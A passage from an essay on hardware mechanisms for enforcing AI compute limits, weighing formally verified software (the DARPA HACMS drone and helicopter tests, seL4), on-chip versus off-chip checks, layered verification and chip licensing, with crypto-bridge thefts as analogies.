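- Any valid message that reached the drone would eventually affect its motors.

The hackers tried again for six weeks with the full source code and failed. In the next phase, they started with complete control of one part of the drone's computer, which ran ordinary camera software. They destroyed the camera software but couldn't reach the flight controls. The separation between the two depended on seL4, a small operating-system core that other researchers had proved correct.

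The researchers applied the same methods to a Boeing helicopter. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they were confident enough to let the hackers attack it in flight with two test pilots on board, and the attack failed. DARPA adds that nobody has broken into the helicopter's system since, and that hackers at the DEF CON conference were later challenged to break into the drone and also failed.

These results are impressive, but they don't establish that the vehicles' software had no exploitable bugs. Fisher and colleagues say that proofs apply only when their assumptions hold, and may guarantee less than users need. CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, still had bugs in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its description of the hardware. A failed attack also shows only that those hackers didn't succeed in the time they had.

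The HACMS programme's assumptions matter even more for chips. The programme did not allow its hackers physical access, and its researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. A chip's owner has physical access. Dalrymple recognises this, and calls protection against physical and electromagnetic attacks "less clearly possible" than secure software.

The closest thing in HACMS to a compute cap was a geofence, a small program that overrode the other software to keep the vehicle inside a fixed area. The researchers used seL4 to protect it from tampering and proved it correct, which they could do because map coordinates define the area exactly. They would have had much more trouble with a rule against flying anywhere dangerous.

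Proofs also take a lot of work. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. The proof for Ethereum's deposit contract, which is far smaller, took about seven person-weeks. Dalrymple expects AI to greatly reduce this work. Even so, if states replaced an entire policy every ten minutes, as his design would allow, they would need a new proof each time. They would not need one to move a cap within a range that an existing proof covered.

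HACMS therefore supports using proofs for the fixed parts of a guarantee processor, such as the code that checks updates and keeps policies separate. It also supports using a narrow policy language, since its researchers relied on one.

### Checks outside the chip

Baker and colleagues are much more pessimistic about security features built into AI chips. They expect these features to have "irreparable design flaws", especially if they are complex or dynamic, unless governments and companies make a major effort. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

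The paper's main reason is that the same chip would have to run the AI and check it. Improving the security might mean slowing down the chip or delaying its release, which its maker has a commercial reason to avoid. The paper allows that existing features might be secure enough, or that companies could build better ones over a longer period. It has not had formal peer review, though it draws on 18 interviews with experts.

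Their conclusion doesn't apply directly to flexHEG, which they class as an "off-chip" system because a separate device watches the AI chip. Such a device can be simpler, and its makers can put security first. But Dalrymple expects future versions to put the guarantee processor on the same silicon as the AI chip. That would make it harder for an owner to separate the two, but it would also bring back some of the problems that Baker and colleagues describe.

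One proposal avoids depending on any single mechanism by using six layers of checks: features inside the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect a violation by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Large AI projects involve many people who might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. But AI may reduce the number of people that future projects need.

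The KelpDAO theft supports using several layers of checks, because false data given to one verifier was enough to release $292 million. It also shows that layers can share weaknesses, because the two altered nodes were less independent than they seemed. Sensors and network readers from the same supplier could likewise fail together. Outside measurements are also imprecise, so they might miss a project that used a small fraction of a country's chips.

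If the other layers worked, the chip policy could be simpler. It might enforce only a few rules that people could state exactly, and leave the doubtful cases to inspectors. But inspectors may discover a violation only after it has happened, and no one can undo a completed training run.

### Licences instead of judgements

A licensing system would require the chip to do even less. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe one in which the chip checks only whether it has a valid licence. People decide elsewhere who deserves a licence, and they can change their criteria without changing the chip's code. O'Gara and colleagues present licensing as one of several options and also value flexible mechanisms, so they aren't arguing against flexHEG.

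The best argument for licences is that the chip never has to work out whether a computation is dangerous. That leaves much less code to get wrong, and designers might be able to prove all of it correct. The old Ethereum Foundation wallet had a similarly simple job, counting signatures before it paid out, and nobody stole from it.

The Ronin bridge is the strongest evidence on the other side. It also did little more than check signatures, and it paid out hundreds of millions of dollars when thieves obtained five of its nine keys. A licensing system would move the danger from the code to the people who issue the licences, and would give them a simple way to shut down a rival's data centres.

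Baker and colleagues suggest a way to reduce that power. The chips' owner would issue the licences from a few designated chips, and the other side would monitor everything those chips sent. The other side would then know which chips had licences but couldn't withhold a licence from any of them. This would protect the owner from a hostile lock-down, but the treaty would then rely on detection instead of enforcement.

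A licence also doesn't control what the chip does while the licence lasts. In 90 days, 100,000 chips each performing 10^15 operations a second could carry out nearly eight times as many operations as a cap of 10^26 would allow. Petrie and Aarne would therefore renew licences only when auditors had evidence that the owner was following the rules. Before each renewal, the auditors would still have to decide which operations belonged to which model.
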